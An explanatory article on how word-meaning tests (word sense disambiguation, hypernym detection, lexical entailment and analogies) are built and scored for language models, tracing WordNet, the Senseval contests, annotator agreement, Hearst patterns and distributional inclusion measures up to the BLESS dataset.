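# Tests of word meaning for language models: word senses, hypernyms, lexical entailment and analogies

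## Four kinds of question about word meaning

Researchers use tests of word meaning, which are sets of short questions, to measure how well a computer program handles the meanings of individual words. Linguists and computer scientists wrote the early tests for programs that worked from dictionaries or from counts of words in text. Later researchers reused these questions, often unchanged, to test language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. Four kinds of question recur in these tests.

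| Item | Expected answer | Name of the task |
|---|---|---|
| In "The doctor gave her a flu shot", is a shot an injection, a throw at a basket or a small measure of spirits? | an injection | word sense disambiguation |
| What is a poodle a kind of? | dog, mammal, animal and others | hypernym discovery |
| Does "dog" imply "animal"? | yes | lexical entailment |
| man : king :: woman : ? | queen | four-term analogy |

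Most adult English speakers can answer these questions easily. Writing several thousand of them with answers that everyone accepts is much harder, and so is deciding what a correct answer is evidence of.

### Senses, synsets and a branch of WordNet

Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, prints the sentence about the flu shot beside four others in which "shot" means something else, such as a measure of whisky or the flight of an arrow. Dictionary makers divide such a word into senses. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Word Senses and WordNet*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, define a sense as "a discrete representation of one aspect of the meaning of a word". A sense inventory, the fixed list of meanings that each word can have, assumes that the uses of a word fall into discrete senses, which some linguists and lexicographers doubt. Word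 sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of choosing from such an inventory the sense that a word has in a given sentence. Human annotators label the sentences beforehand, and their labels form the answer key.

The list of senses need not come from a dictionary. Jurafsky and Martin note that a program that translates into Spanish might use the Spanish translations of "bass" as its senses, *lubina* for the fish and *bajo* for the instrument. The Word-in-Context (WiC) test uses no list of senses. The system receives two sentences that share a word, such as one about the bed of a river and one about a bed for sleeping, and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both.

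Most English tests nevertheless take their senses from WordNet, a database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share a meaning. In *Introduction to WordNet*, for example, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) use {board, plank} for the piece of lumber and {board, committee} for the group of people. When no synonym is suitable, as for "board" meaning a lodger's meals, a gloss (a short dictionary-style definition) distinguishes the sense from the word's other senses. Most synsets had a gloss by the time of Miller's *WordNet* (1995). Miller, Beckwith and colleagues wrote that a synset only signals that a concept exists, to a reader who speaks English and already has the concept, and does not explain it.

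WordNet 3.0 has 117,798 nouns and 11,529 verbs, by Jurafsky and Martin's count, with an average of 1.23 senses per noun and 2.16 per verb. The averages are low because most words in any dictionary are rare and have one meaning. Common words have more senses. The noun "bass", for example, has eight. Princeton no longer develops WordNet, but volunteers maintain a successor, Open English Wordnet, with 120,564 synsets.

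Besides grouping words, WordNet links the groups. The most important link between nouns is "is a kind of". Starting from the poodle and going upward, one branch runs:

poodle → dog → canine → carnivore → placental mammal → mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal

In a pair such as "dog" and "poodle", the broader term is the hypernym and the narrower one is the hyponym. "Dog" is also a hyponym of "animal". A hierarchy of terms linked this way is a taxonomy. HyperDic's *poodle* page, which displays WordNet's data, defines a poodle as "an intelligent dog with a heavy curly solid-colored coat" and lists the toy, miniature, standard and large poodle beneath it. Miller and colleagues decided whether a link belongs in the hierarchy by whether native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". They describe the relation as transitive, so a poodle is an animal even though eight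 steps separate the two, and as asymmetrical, since an animal is not a kind of poodle.

Both properties make tests harder to write. Because the relation is transitive, every term above "poodle" correctly answers the question of what a poodle is, though few people would volunteer "chordate". The test writer has to decide how far up to accept answers, and whether "dog" deserves more credit than "animal". Another difficulty is that the links join senses, but a question usually contains only a word. Jurafsky and Martin trace two senses of "bass" upward. The bass who sings leads to musician, performer and person, while the bass that someone plays leads to musical instrument, device and artefact. The chains meet only at the very abstract "whole, unit". A request for the hypernyms of "bass" without a sentence around it therefore has several sets of right answers.

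### When one word implies another

Lexical entailment is the relation between two words when a sentence that contains the first implies the same sentence with the second in its place. If a dog is in the garden, an animal is in the garden. Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016), in *HyperLex*, make the point with a cat, and observe that many inferences between whole sentences depend on relations of this kind between their words. In logical notation the fact about dogs is

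∀x (dog(x) → animal(x)),

or in words, everything that is a dog is also an animal. Substitution in the other direction fails, because the animal in the garden may be a hedgehog.

The definition applies only to plain affirmative sentences, because negation reverses the direction of the entailment. "There is no animal in the garden" implies "There is no dog in the garden", but not the other way round. A system that had only learned to accept "animal" wherever it had seen "dog" would wrongly infer that there is no animal in the garden from the fact that there is no dog.

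Researchers have used "lexical entailment" in two ways, which makes some published scores hard to compare. Vulić and colleagues use it only for the "is a kind of" relation. Others apply it more loosely, to any pair in which a meaning of one word implies a meaning of the other and the first can stand in for the second in some typical contexts. Peter Turney and Saif Mohammad argued that "glass" should entail "fragile", since someone who drops the glass has dropped something fragile. A test of the "is a kind of" relation would mark this pair as wrong, because a glass is not a kind of fragile.

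Tests of entailment also differ in whether the system must detect the relation or only judge its direction. Some use only pairs in which the relation holds, and the system has to say which word is broader. In others, the system must first distinguish such pairs from synonyms, part-whole pairs and unrelated words. A program that always picked the more general-sounding word could do well at judging direction without being able to tell whether the two words were related.

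### Words as lists of numbers

Few of the systems that take these tests look words up in WordNet and stop there. Most represent a word by numbers, on the principle that words which occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, begin with simple counts from Wikipedia. They take three context words, "pie", "data" and "computer", and count how often each one appears near some other word. "Cherry" gets the numbers 442, 8 and 2; "digital" gets 5, 1683 and 1670; "information" gets 5, 3982 and 3325. Each list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in space, and two words are similar to the extent that their arrows point the same way. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

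cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| × |w|)

Here |v| is the length of the arrow, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Dividing by the lengths keeps frequent words, which have large counts, from looking similar to everything. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is 0.018 for "cherry" and "information" and 0.996 for "digital" and "information".

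Practical systems replace the raw counts with a word embedding, a shorter list of perhaps 300 numbers that a program learns from the words around each word. The program word2vec, released by Google researchers in 2013, learns its embeddings by predicting whether one word is likely to appear near another. The individual numbers no longer stand for anything a person could name, but the cosine works on them just as before. Differences between embeddings also carry some information about how words are related. The university lecture *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) gives an example in which the step from "vine" to "grape" is roughly parallel to the step from "tree" to "apple". A program can attempt the analogy man : king :: woman : ? by looking for the word whose embedding is nearest to king minus man plus woman.

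This kind of similarity is a crude measure for the other tasks. Cosine is symmetric, so the score for "dog" and "animal" alone cannot show which word is broader. Opposites appear in similar sentences, so their vectors end up close together; Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "up" and "down". An ordinary embedding also gives each word a single vector for all its uses, so "shot" has the same vector whether it means an injection or a measure of whisky.

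Contextual representations deal with that last difficulty. A model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes a separate list of numbers, or vector, for each occurrence of a word, and the vector depends on the rest of the sentence. The "shot" a doctor gives and the "shot" someone drinks therefore have different vectors. To identify the sense of a new occurrence, a program can average the vectors of the occurrences annotators have labelled with each sense, then choose the sense whose average is closest to the new vector.

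### Putting the question in words

A tester can question a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, directly in text instead of using vectors. This text is called a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions and the item to solve, while a few-shot prompt also includes several solved examples. For word senses, Navigli describes a format called definition selection, in which the model receives a sentence, the word in question and its candidate WordNet glosses, and must pick one gloss. Other researchers propose a single sense and ask the model to label it true or false.

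The question format affects how a score should be interpreted. A model that guesses at random gets half the true-or-false items right, but only one in eight when it has to choose among the eight noun senses of "bass". Wording can matter too, and Navigli's survey mentions multilingual evaluations in which results varied with the prompt. Open questions are harder to score because the model may give a sensible answer that isn't in the answer key. If the key gives "dog" for "poodle", for example, test designers must decide in advance whether to accept "pet".

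### What a score needs beside it

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items that a system answers correctly. It works well for questions with one right answer, such as the analogy about the king, but poorly for tests in which one answer is much more common than the rest. If 90 of 100 word pairs are unrelated, a program that always answers "no entailment" has an accuracy of 90% even though it finds no entailments.

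Researchers therefore often report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the system found. Imagine an answer key that lists four hypernyms for "poodle": dog, canine, mammal and animal. A system replies with dog, animal and pet. Two of its three answers are in the key, a precision of 0.67, and it has found two of the four, a recall of 0.5. The F1 score combines the two figures:

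F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the poodle, F1 is 0.57. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A system that answered with every noun in English would have perfect recall and almost no precision, so its F1 would be close to zero, although the ordinary average of the two would be about 0.5. In WSD, if each item has one right sense and the system gives exactly one answer to every item, precision, recall, F1 and accuracy are equal, which is why the literature uses F1 and accuracy interchangeably.

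None of these figures means much alone. Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, complained that nobody could tell whether 70% on a word like "interest" was good or bad. They proposed reporting two other numbers with every score. One is the score of a program that ignores the sentence and always chooses the word's most common sense, now known as the most-frequent-sense baseline. Yarowsky's system scored 94% on "issue", below the baseline's 96%. It scored 91% on "bow", but the baseline there was only 48%, so the lower score was a much greater achievement. Gale and colleagues used the test data to find the most common sense, which made their baseline a little stronger than a real program of the same type would be. They also drew 97 words at random and found that 67 had only one sense. A test that includes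 such words gives credit for answers that require no disambiguation.

The other number is how often people agree with one another. If people who read the same sentences disagree about the senses, a system that disagrees with the answer key is not necessarily wrong. Gale and colleagues cite an experiment by Julia Jorgensen in which judges agreed only 68% of the time; in their own experiments, under quite different conditions, agreement reached 96.8%. A system that scores 80% is well short of people on a task like Gale's. On a task like Jorgensen's, it matches the key more often than the judges matched each other, but this doesn't show that it understands the words better than they do, because it may have learned the habits of the particular people who wrote the key.

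Another question is what a high score on such items shows about a system's grasp of meaning. Scores were high by 2026. Navigli reports that the best commercial language models perform about as well on word senses as systems built only for that task, though models still often go wrong when a word has one of its less common meanings. A model can therefore have a high average score and still be strongly biased towards a word's usual sense. Miller and colleagues also noted, much earlier, that a synset only identifies a concept for someone who already has it. A person who picks {board, committee} for a sentence about a company's directors knows what a committee is, while a program that picks the same synset may also have that concept in some sense or may have learned only which words tend to appear together.

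## Dictionary senses and human agreement, 1949 to 2010

The idea that a program could determine a word's meaning from the words around it predates any test of it. In *Translation*, a memorandum on translating by computer, Weaver (1949) asked readers to imagine a page behind an opaque mask with a hole one word wide. A reader who sees only "fast" cannot tell whether it means "rapid" or "motionless". If the hole is widened to show N words on either side, the meaning becomes clear once N is large enough. Weaver wanted to know the smallest N that would give the right meaning in a tolerable share of cases, and expected it to be close to zero for mathematics and larger for sociology.

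This made ambiguity measurable, although Weaver did not measure it. It also assumed that each occurrence of a word has one meaning. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already told Weaver that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for mechanical translation, and that a word like "get" carried too great a burden. Weaver replied that a computer could store "get up" and "get over" as if they were single words. A vocabulary of 2,000 words has only four million such pairs. But with two words of context on each side, the same vocabulary gives 2,000⁵ possible phrases, or 32 million billion, and Weaver conceded that no machine could list them all.

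### Counting shared words

Michael Lesk's method of 1986 needed no list of phrases, because it took its clues from a dictionary. Lesk looked for words that the glosses of neighbouring words had in common. Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig (2000), in *English SENSEVAL*, used a simpler version, which compares the glosses with the sentence itself. Jurafsky and Martin work through it with a sentence about a bank that can guarantee deposits because it invests in mortgage securities. The program collects the words in WordNet's gloss and examples for each sense of "bank", leaves out function words such as "the", and counts how many also occur in the sentence:

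| Sense of "bank" | Words shared with the sentence | Count |
|---|---|---|
| financial institution | deposits, mortgage | 2 |
| sloping land beside water | none | 0 |

The method chooses the financial sense, but only "deposits" comes from the gloss. "Mortgage" comes from an example sentence, so the method depends heavily on how many examples the dictionary gives. For "The bank refused my loan", the count is zero for both senses, and Jurafsky and Martin's version then chooses the word's most frequent sense. Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig refined the count by giving each shared word a weight of −log p, where p is the fraction of the dictionary's definitions and examples that contain it, so rarer words count for more.

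### SemCor and the Senseval contests

Programs could instead learn from sentences that people had labelled. In the early 1990s George Miller's group at Princeton labelled part of the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts, with WordNet senses. The result, SemCor, has about 226,000 labelled words. For the word "fruit" in a sentence about the taste of avocados, for example, the annotators had to choose between the part of a plant that bears seeds, the yield of something, and the consequence of an effort. Researchers could train programs on SemCor and also score them against it.

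Fair comparison still required sentences that were new to every program. From 1998 a series of contests called Senseval supplied them. The organisers of the first English contest chose 35 words and 8,448 occurrences of them for programs to label. This format is called a lexical sample. In the other common format, all-words, programs label every content word in a text. The senses came from HECTOR, a dictionary that Oxford University Press had developed together with a corpus, rather than from WordNet. The organisers chose HECTOR partly because its makers had already labelled their corpus, so the contest could have gone ahead even if it had received no funds for annotation.

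The organisers received the funds and hired professional lexicographers. Two or three labelled each occurrence, and another settled any disagreement. Then two lexicographers who had not seen the material repeated the procedure for four words, again with arbitration. The two sets of answers matched on 95% of 1,057 occurrences. Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig took this as validating the whole enterprise. It shows that the procedure gives stable answers, but 95% is the agreement between two arbitrated results, and two individuals working alone would usually agree less.

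The best programs scored between 75% and 80% overall, with top scores above 80% on nouns and about 70% on verbs. Programs that trained on labelled examples of the test words clearly beat those that did not. Yet most entrants did worse than the carefully implemented version of Lesk's 1986 count that used the same kind of information as they did.

For the second contest, in 2001, the English organisers switched to WordNet. Kilgarriff (2003), in *No-bureaucracy evaluation*, lists the results for several languages, some of which appear here in percent:

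| Task | Agreement between annotators | Most-frequent-sense baseline | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, all-words | 75 | 57 | 69 |
| English, lexical sample | 86 | 48 | 64 |
| Basque, lexical sample | 75 | 65 | 76 |
| Spanish, lexical sample | 64 | 48 | 65 |
| Estonian, all-words | 72 | 85 | 67 |

The English lexical-sample scores are for programs that had training examples. The organisers did not all calculate agreement in the same way, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The Estonian program scored 67%, 18 points below a baseline that ignored the sentences, while the English program scored 69%, 12 points above its baseline. In Basque and Spanish, the best program matched the answer key slightly more often than the annotators matched each other.

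According to Navigli, scores for trained programs then stayed at 70 to 73% F1, depending on the setting, until the neural models of the mid-2010s.

### Why the commonest sense is so hard to beat

A program that always gives the commonest sense does well because most words use their senses very unequally. Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig measured the inequality by entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the word's occurrences that have sense x. A word with two equally common senses has an entropy of 1. If one of the two accounts for 90% of the occurrences, the entropy falls to 0.47. "Generous" and "slight" each had six senses in the contest's dictionary, which makes the maximum entropy 2.58. "Generous" had an entropy of 2.30 and "slight" only 1.28, so someone who always guesses the most common sense will be right much more often for "slight" than for "generous".

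Entropy predicted the programs' scores better than the number of senses did, so a long dictionary entry is weak evidence that a word is difficult. Across the contest, the correlation with scores was −0.51 for entropy and −0.26 for the number of senses. Among programs with training examples, the correlations were −0.70 and −0.25.

WordNet's layout also makes the baseline easy to use. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, WordNet generally lists a word's senses in order of their frequency in SemCor, so the first sense is usually the most common. Many programs chose the first sense whenever they had too little training data for a word, so part of their score came from the baseline.

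If 60 of a test's 100 items use a word in its most common sense, a program that always picks the most common sense scores 60% without reading the sentences. Another program that gets 54 of those 60 right and 16 of the other 40 scores 70%, ten points above this baseline, but it is still wrong on 60% of the items with less common senses. Those are the only items where reading the sentence could improve on the baseline, so a reader needs the score on them as well as the overall score.

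### How often people agree

Skewed senses distort agreement between people too, since two annotators who both favour the common sense will often coincide by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₐ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₐ is the agreement observed and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 occurrences of a word with two senses and agree on 70. If both senses are equally common in their labels, chance alone would give agreement on 50, and

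κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

If two annotators each divide their labels evenly between two senses, they will agree by chance on 50% of items. Agreement on 70% of items then gives a kappa of 0.40, meaning 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each annotator instead gives one sense 90% of the labels, chance agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and agreement on 90% of items gives a kappa of only 0.44. Raw figures of 70% and 90% can thus describe nearly the same amount of agreement beyond chance.

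Kilgarriff objected to kappa because readers can judge a plain agreement figure such as 90%, but can't judge a kappa without knowing how it was calculated. He also objected that the published advice on what counts as a good kappa is contradictory. In Senseval, the number of available labels varied from word to word and annotators could give more than one, so any calculation of kappa needed further assumptions. It is sensible to report both percentage agreement and kappa.

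Ng, Lim and Foo (1999), in *A Case Study on Inter-Annotator Agreement for Word Sense Disambiguation*, measured how often two groups of annotators chose the same WordNet sense for a word. One group had labelled SemCor, and the other had independently labelled a corpus at the researchers' laboratory in Singapore. The two corpora shared 30,315 labelled sentences, covering 191 frequent nouns and verbs. The groups chose the same sense in 57% of these sentences, and the average kappa was 0.32, far below the 0.8 that the researchers considered good agreement.

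The most common senses accounted for 53.2% of the same sentences, according to Ng (2000) in *Collaborative effort*, a message to a mailing list. The second group of people therefore matched the first only about three and a half points more often than a program that always chose the most common sense would have. Ng pointed out that many of the 191 words are heavily skewed towards one sense. On the less skewed half, human agreement was higher than this baseline by 10% for nouns and 16% for verbs. People were plainly using the context, but their labels were too noisy for a program's last few points of accuracy to matter much.

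Ng and colleagues blamed WordNet's fine distinctions for annotators' disagreements, and tested this with a program that repeatedly merged whichever two senses of a word would raise kappa most, until kappa reached 0.8. For the noun "change", annotators had used seven senses, including the event of changing, the act of changing something, the result of a change, and two senses to do with coins. They agreed on 38% of the sentences, with a kappa slightly below zero. After the program merged all the senses about alteration into one and all those about coins into another, they agreed on every sentence.

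For 53 nouns, merging cut the average number of senses from 7.6 to 4.0 and raised agreement from 63% to 94%. The results for 42 verbs were similar. For the remaining 96 words, half of the list, kappa reached 0.8 only when the program had merged all the senses into one, which leaves nothing to disambiguate. The high agreement on the other words is also less impressive than it looks, because the program chose its mergers to remove the same disagreements that Ng and colleagues then used to evaluate it. They therefore recommended that people check the merged senses before anyone used them in a test.

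Fine sense distinctions explain only part of the disagreement. In *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators*, Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues gave about six equally trained annotators a hundred sentences for each of ten words. Agreement varied widely between words, but not in line with the number of senses WordNet lists for them. Differences between annotators also matter. In *Lexical knowledge and human disagreement on a WSD task*, Murray and Green (2004) tested the lexical knowledge of 27 people and had them judge senses in material from the second Senseval. The difference in knowledge between two people predicted disagreement, but a person's own level did not. If that is right, lexicographers may agree with one another partly because they have similar lexical knowledge, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer key is correct. Researchers reopened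 this question in the 2020s, when they tested lexicographers again and revised the answer keys of the Senseval and SemEval contests.

### Kilgarriff's argument

Adam Kilgarriff, who coordinated the first Senseval, had a more radical explanation for the disagreements. He argued in 1997 that sense lists do not describe anything that exists independently of the people who write them. The version of the paper now in circulation, *I don't believe in word senses* (Kilgarriff, 2008), takes its title from a remark by the lexicographer Sue Atkins.

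Dictionaries divide the same word differently. One learner's dictionary of the 1990s gave "knife" separate senses for the weapon and the piece of cutlery, while another had a single sense for an object with a blade. Lexicographers call the first choice splitting and the second lumping, and they know that the opposite choice would often have been just as good. They still divide words into senses because buyers expect a numbered list, and because a dictionary can't settle arguments without clear boundaries between senses.

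Kilgarriff considers one of the better linguistic tests for deciding which dictionary is right, but it gives clear results only for words whose senses were not in dispute. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" cannot mean that Mary brought a fish and Agnes a weapon, so "pike" is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" can mean that one raised his left hand and the other his right, so "hand" has one sense that covers both. Speakers are unsure whether "Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry" can mean that Ellen bought seedlings and Harry bought something for dinner, and with a little ingenuity one can often invent a context that makes the mixed reading acceptable.

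Kilgarriff then describes how lexicographers call up many citations of a word (real sentences that contain it) and sort them into groups that seem to belong together. They work out what the members of a group have in common only after sorting them, and then write a definition. On this account, the citations are the basic facts and a sense is a cluster of them. Two uses have the same sense in a given dictionary if its lexicographer would have put them in the same cluster.

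The number of clusters a word's examples are sorted into depends on the purpose of the sorting. The British National Corpus has 715 examples of "handbag" and its forms. About 97% concern the ordinary bag, but in some a handbag is a comic weapon, an association that owes much to Margaret Thatcher, and in others the word means a kind of dance music. A general dictionary leaves these uses out because they are rare or easy to guess, but a dictionary of music journalism from the early 1990s would have needed the music sense. Kilgarriff concludes that a task-independent set of senses for a language is not a coherent idea.

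A program may therefore do well on WordNet's senses and be of no use for a particular job. Kilgarriff's companion paper, *What is word sense disambiguation good for?*, goes through the possible jobs. Translators into Russian must choose between two words for "blue", one for light blue and one for dark, though English speakers do not think "blue" ambiguous. The need is slight in document search, where one experiment on a small specialist collection suggested that even perfect disambiguation would improve results by only 2%. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation just one more NLP task?* adds that writers use words in new senses. With any fixed list of senses, this limits how well people can label a text in advance and therefore how high a program can score.

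The argument is stronger against tests that treat WordNet as a description of English than against testing word senses at all. Kilgarriff accepted that some cases are clear. For example, when a person pays attention to a sentence about a pike, it is almost always worth knowing whether the pike is a fish. Kilgarriff also kept organising contests, and by 2003 regarded the fixed list of senses as a manageable way to begin, but wanted later contests to resemble the Japanese one of 2001, in which programs had to find a suitable translation.

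### Coarser senses and graded judgments

Most researchers who accepted that there was a problem kept the sense inventory but made it coarser. Staff on OntoNotes, a large annotation project of the 2000s, examined a small sample of real sentences for each word, grouped the word's WordNet senses, and kept only groupings on which annotators could agree about 90% of the time. SemEval-2007, the contest that succeeded Senseval, included a coarse-grained task that scored programs on clusters of WordNet senses.

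This reply is a concession that annotators cannot reliably apply many of WordNet's distinctions. It does not address Kilgarriff's point about purpose, because agreement is a reason to keep a distinction only if the aim is a reliable answer key. English annotators would agree perfectly if "blue" had a single sense, but a translator into Russian would still need two. Some applications may also need the fine distinctions that annotators find hard. Merging two senses also affects how scores compare, because the share of the most common sense can only stay the same or grow, so the baseline can rise along with the scores. A score of 80% on coarse senses may therefore reflect less success at reading context than 70% on fine ones.

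Other researchers kept the fine senses but no longer made annotators choose one, and by 2009 they had begun to collect graded judgments. In a scheme called WSsim, annotators rated how well each dictionary sense applied to an occurrence of a word. For example, "paper" in a sentence about an evening paper's editorial policy might score high for the publisher and moderately for the printed object. In another scheme, Usim, annotators rated how similar in meaning two occurrences of a word were, without using dictionary senses. The annotators used the whole scale, often judged that several senses of a word applied to some degree, and agreed well with one another.

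WSsim drops the assumption, present since Weaver, that each occurrence has a single meaning. Usim also drops the sense inventory, which brings it close to Kilgarriff's view, since it treats occurrences as the basic facts and leaves open how to group them. But the graded ratings correlated strongly with traditional labels, which would be surprising if the choice of a single sense had been arbitrary. Graded ratings are less convenient to collect and score. In Usim, ten occurrences of one word make 45 pairs to rate. A program's ratings also can't simply be right or wrong, so accuracy and F1 apply only after someone decides how close a program's rating must be to the human one to count as correct.

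## Detecting hypernyms and lexical entailment, 1992 to 2018

WordNet links "poodle" to "dog" because someone at Princeton entered the link by hand. In 1992 its noun hierarchy had about 34,000 word forms, which left out many everyday expressions. Few dictionaries list "broken bone", for example, although readers know that a broken bone is an injury. Marti Hearst, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted a program to collect such links from ordinary text.

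Hearst (1992), in *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora*, started from an encyclopedia sentence about "the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang". A reader who has never heard of a Bambara ndang will conclude that it is a kind of bow lute, even with only a vague idea of what a bow lute is. A program can draw the same conclusion by searching for "such as", without analysing the rest of the sentence. Hearst listed six patterns of this kind:

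| Pattern | Example | One link it yields |
|---|---|---|
| X such as Y | the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang | Bambara ndang → bow lute |
| such X as Y | such authors as Herrick, Goldsmith, and Shakespeare | Shakespeare → author |
| Y or other X | bruises, wounds, broken bones or other injuries | broken bone → injury |
| Y and other X | temples, treasuries, and other important civic buildings | temple → civic building |
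| X including Y | all common-law countries, including Canada and England | Canada → common-law country |
| X especially Y | most European countries, especially France, England, and Spain | France → European country |

Hearst noticed the first three patterns while reading. To find more, Hearst took a pair known to be correct, looked for places where its two words occur close together, and noted recurring wording. "England" and "country" led to "and other" and "including", and "tank" and "vehicle" led to "especially". This did not work well for parts and wholes, because the wording that joins a part to its whole also expresses other relations.

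Hearst then ran a program to find the "such as" pattern in an encyclopedia of 8.6 million words. The phrase occurred in 7,067 sentences, but these gave only 152 links between nouns without modifiers. WordNet contained both words for 106 of the links, and it already linked 61 of those pairs. The other 45 were not necessarily mistakes, since part of the purpose was to find gaps in WordNet. Hearst judged the quality high overall, though the links also included "king" as a kind of institution and "aircraft" as a kind of target. The low yield was a bigger problem, with about 20 million words of the *New York Times* producing only 46 links.

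In 2004 Rion Snow and colleagues replaced the hand-written list with patterns that a program learned. For each pair of words, the program collected every grammatical path that joined them in a sentence, and a classifier learned which paths indicate a hypernym. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan, 2016) tested this approach on pairs from WordNet and three other databases, and reported a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.45. That recall overstates the method's coverage, because the test included only pairs joined by at least two different paths in Wikipedia, and a pattern method can find nothing for two words that never share a sentence.

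### The distributional inclusion hypothesis

Distributional methods avoid this limit because they collect the contexts of each word separately and then compare them. Cosine is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two words is broader. In 2005 Maayan Geffet and Ido Dagan proposed that most of the characteristic contexts of a narrow word should also be contexts of the broader word, an idea that became known as the distributional inclusion hypothesis. For example, if writers mention dogs that eat, run and have fur, they should also mention animals that do, and they should use "animal" in other contexts that do not suit "dog".

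Julie Weeds and David Weir had already published a suitable measure in 2003. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, compare it with many later ones. For a narrow word x and a broad word y, it is

WeedsPrec(x → y) = (sum of x's weights for the contexts that x and y share) / (sum of all x's weights).

A weight expresses how strongly a word goes with a context, and may simply be a count. Suppose the weights for "dog" and "animal" are these:

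| Context | dog | animal |
|---|---|---|
| bark | 3 | 0 |
| eat | 2 | 3 |
| fur | 2 | 1 |
| run | 1 | 2 |
| wild | 0 | 4 |
| zoo | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 12 |

"Animal" shares every context of "dog" except "bark", so the score from "dog" to "animal" is (2 + 2 + 1)/8, or about 0.63. The score from "animal" to "dog" is (3 + 1 + 2)/12, or 0.50. The first score is higher, so "animal" is more likely to be the hypernym.

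The formula ignores how strongly the broad word goes with a shared context. A very common word, which occurs at least once with almost everything, will therefore seem to include most rarer words. Daoud Clarke's version of 2009 counts only the smaller of the two weights for each shared context, which lowers the scores in the example to 4/8 and 4/12. Synonyms cause another difficulty. "Elevator" and "lift" share many contexts, so each appears to include the other. In 2012 Alessandro Lenci and Giulia Benotto combined Clarke's score, here written C, with a penalty for inclusion in the wrong direction:

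invCL(x → y) = √( C(x → y) × (1 − C(y → x)) )

For "dog" and "animal" this gives √(0.50 × 0.67) = 0.58, compared with 0.41 for the reversed pair. Two words with identical contexts and weights would score 0.

A vertebrate can bark and a mammal can arrest a thief, as Shwartz and colleagues point out, but hardly anyone writes this, because a writer who knows that the animal is a dog will usually call it a dog. The contexts of a general word therefore tend, at best, to include those of a more specific word. Other measures test only whether one word is more general than the other. SLQS, which Enrico Santus and colleagues published in 2014, relies on the idea that general words occur in less informative contexts. It often misclassifies parts as kinds. For example, Israel is in some sense broader than a kibbutz, but a kibbutz is not a kind of Israel.

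### Direction, and how "no" reverses it

Entailment runs from the narrow word to the broad one in a plain sentence, and the other way after "no". Both facts follow from the relation between two sets. Every dog is an animal, so the set of dogs, D, lies inside the set of animals, A. Let G be the set of things in the garden. "A dog is in the garden" means that D and G have a member in common, and that member is also in A. "No animal is in the garden" means that A and G have no member in common. If a set has no member in G, neither does any smaller set inside it. In symbols, when D ⊆ A:

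D ∩ G ≠ ∅ implies A ∩ G ≠ ∅

A ∩ G = ∅ implies D ∩ G = ∅

Like the negative word "no", "every" reverses the direction of entailment for the noun directly after it, so "Every animal eats" implies "Every dog eats". The rest of such a sentence keeps the ordinary direction. For example, "Every pet here is a dog" implies "Every pet here is an animal".

Tests that present a pair of words without a sentence assume an affirmative statement. Measures of inclusion do not account for negation, because simple context counts do not separate affirmed from denied statements. "The dog did not bark" adds one to the count of "bark" for "dog", just as "The dog barked" does. Later tests of prompted language models put the two words into a sentence, where negation can matter.

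### BLESS

To compare the measures, researchers needed word pairs with known relations, including wrong answers that were not too easy to reject. In 2011 Marco Baroni and Alessandro Lenci published BLESS, which pairs 200 concrete English nouns, half of them for living things, with words related to them in several ways.

| Relation of the second word | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| hypernym | 1,337 | goldfish, animal |
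| member of the same category | 3,565 | cat, monkey |
| part or material | 2,943 | goldfish, eye |
| attribute | 2,731 | dress, feminine |
| event | 3,824 | coat, wear |
| none (random word) | 12,154 | cloak, hurl |

To test only direction, researchers use the 1,337 hypernym pairs and ask which word in each is broader. For detection, they use all 26,554 pairs and ask which ones are hypernym pairs. A later variant, BiBLESS, combines the two tasks by labeling (cat, animal) 1, (cat, monkey) 0 and (animal, cat) −1. In all these versions the system receives a pair of words, so it does not have to search a whole vocabulary for a hypernym.

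Only 5% of the pairs in BLESS are hypernym pairs, so a system that rejects every pair is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often report average precision instead. The system ranks the pairs, and researchers average the precision at each rank where a hypernym pair appears. If a list has three hypernym pairs, at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87.

In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz and colleagues tested unsupervised measures, which learn from no labelled pairs. The best measure for separating hypernyms from everything else in BLESS had an average precision of 0.54 over the top 100 pairs, but only 0.051 over the whole ranking, which is about what a random order would give. The measures did much better when they had to separate hypernyms from only one other relation at a time. A variant of SLQS had or shared the best score against parts, attributes and members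 of the same category, and a similarity measure called APSyn had the best score against events.

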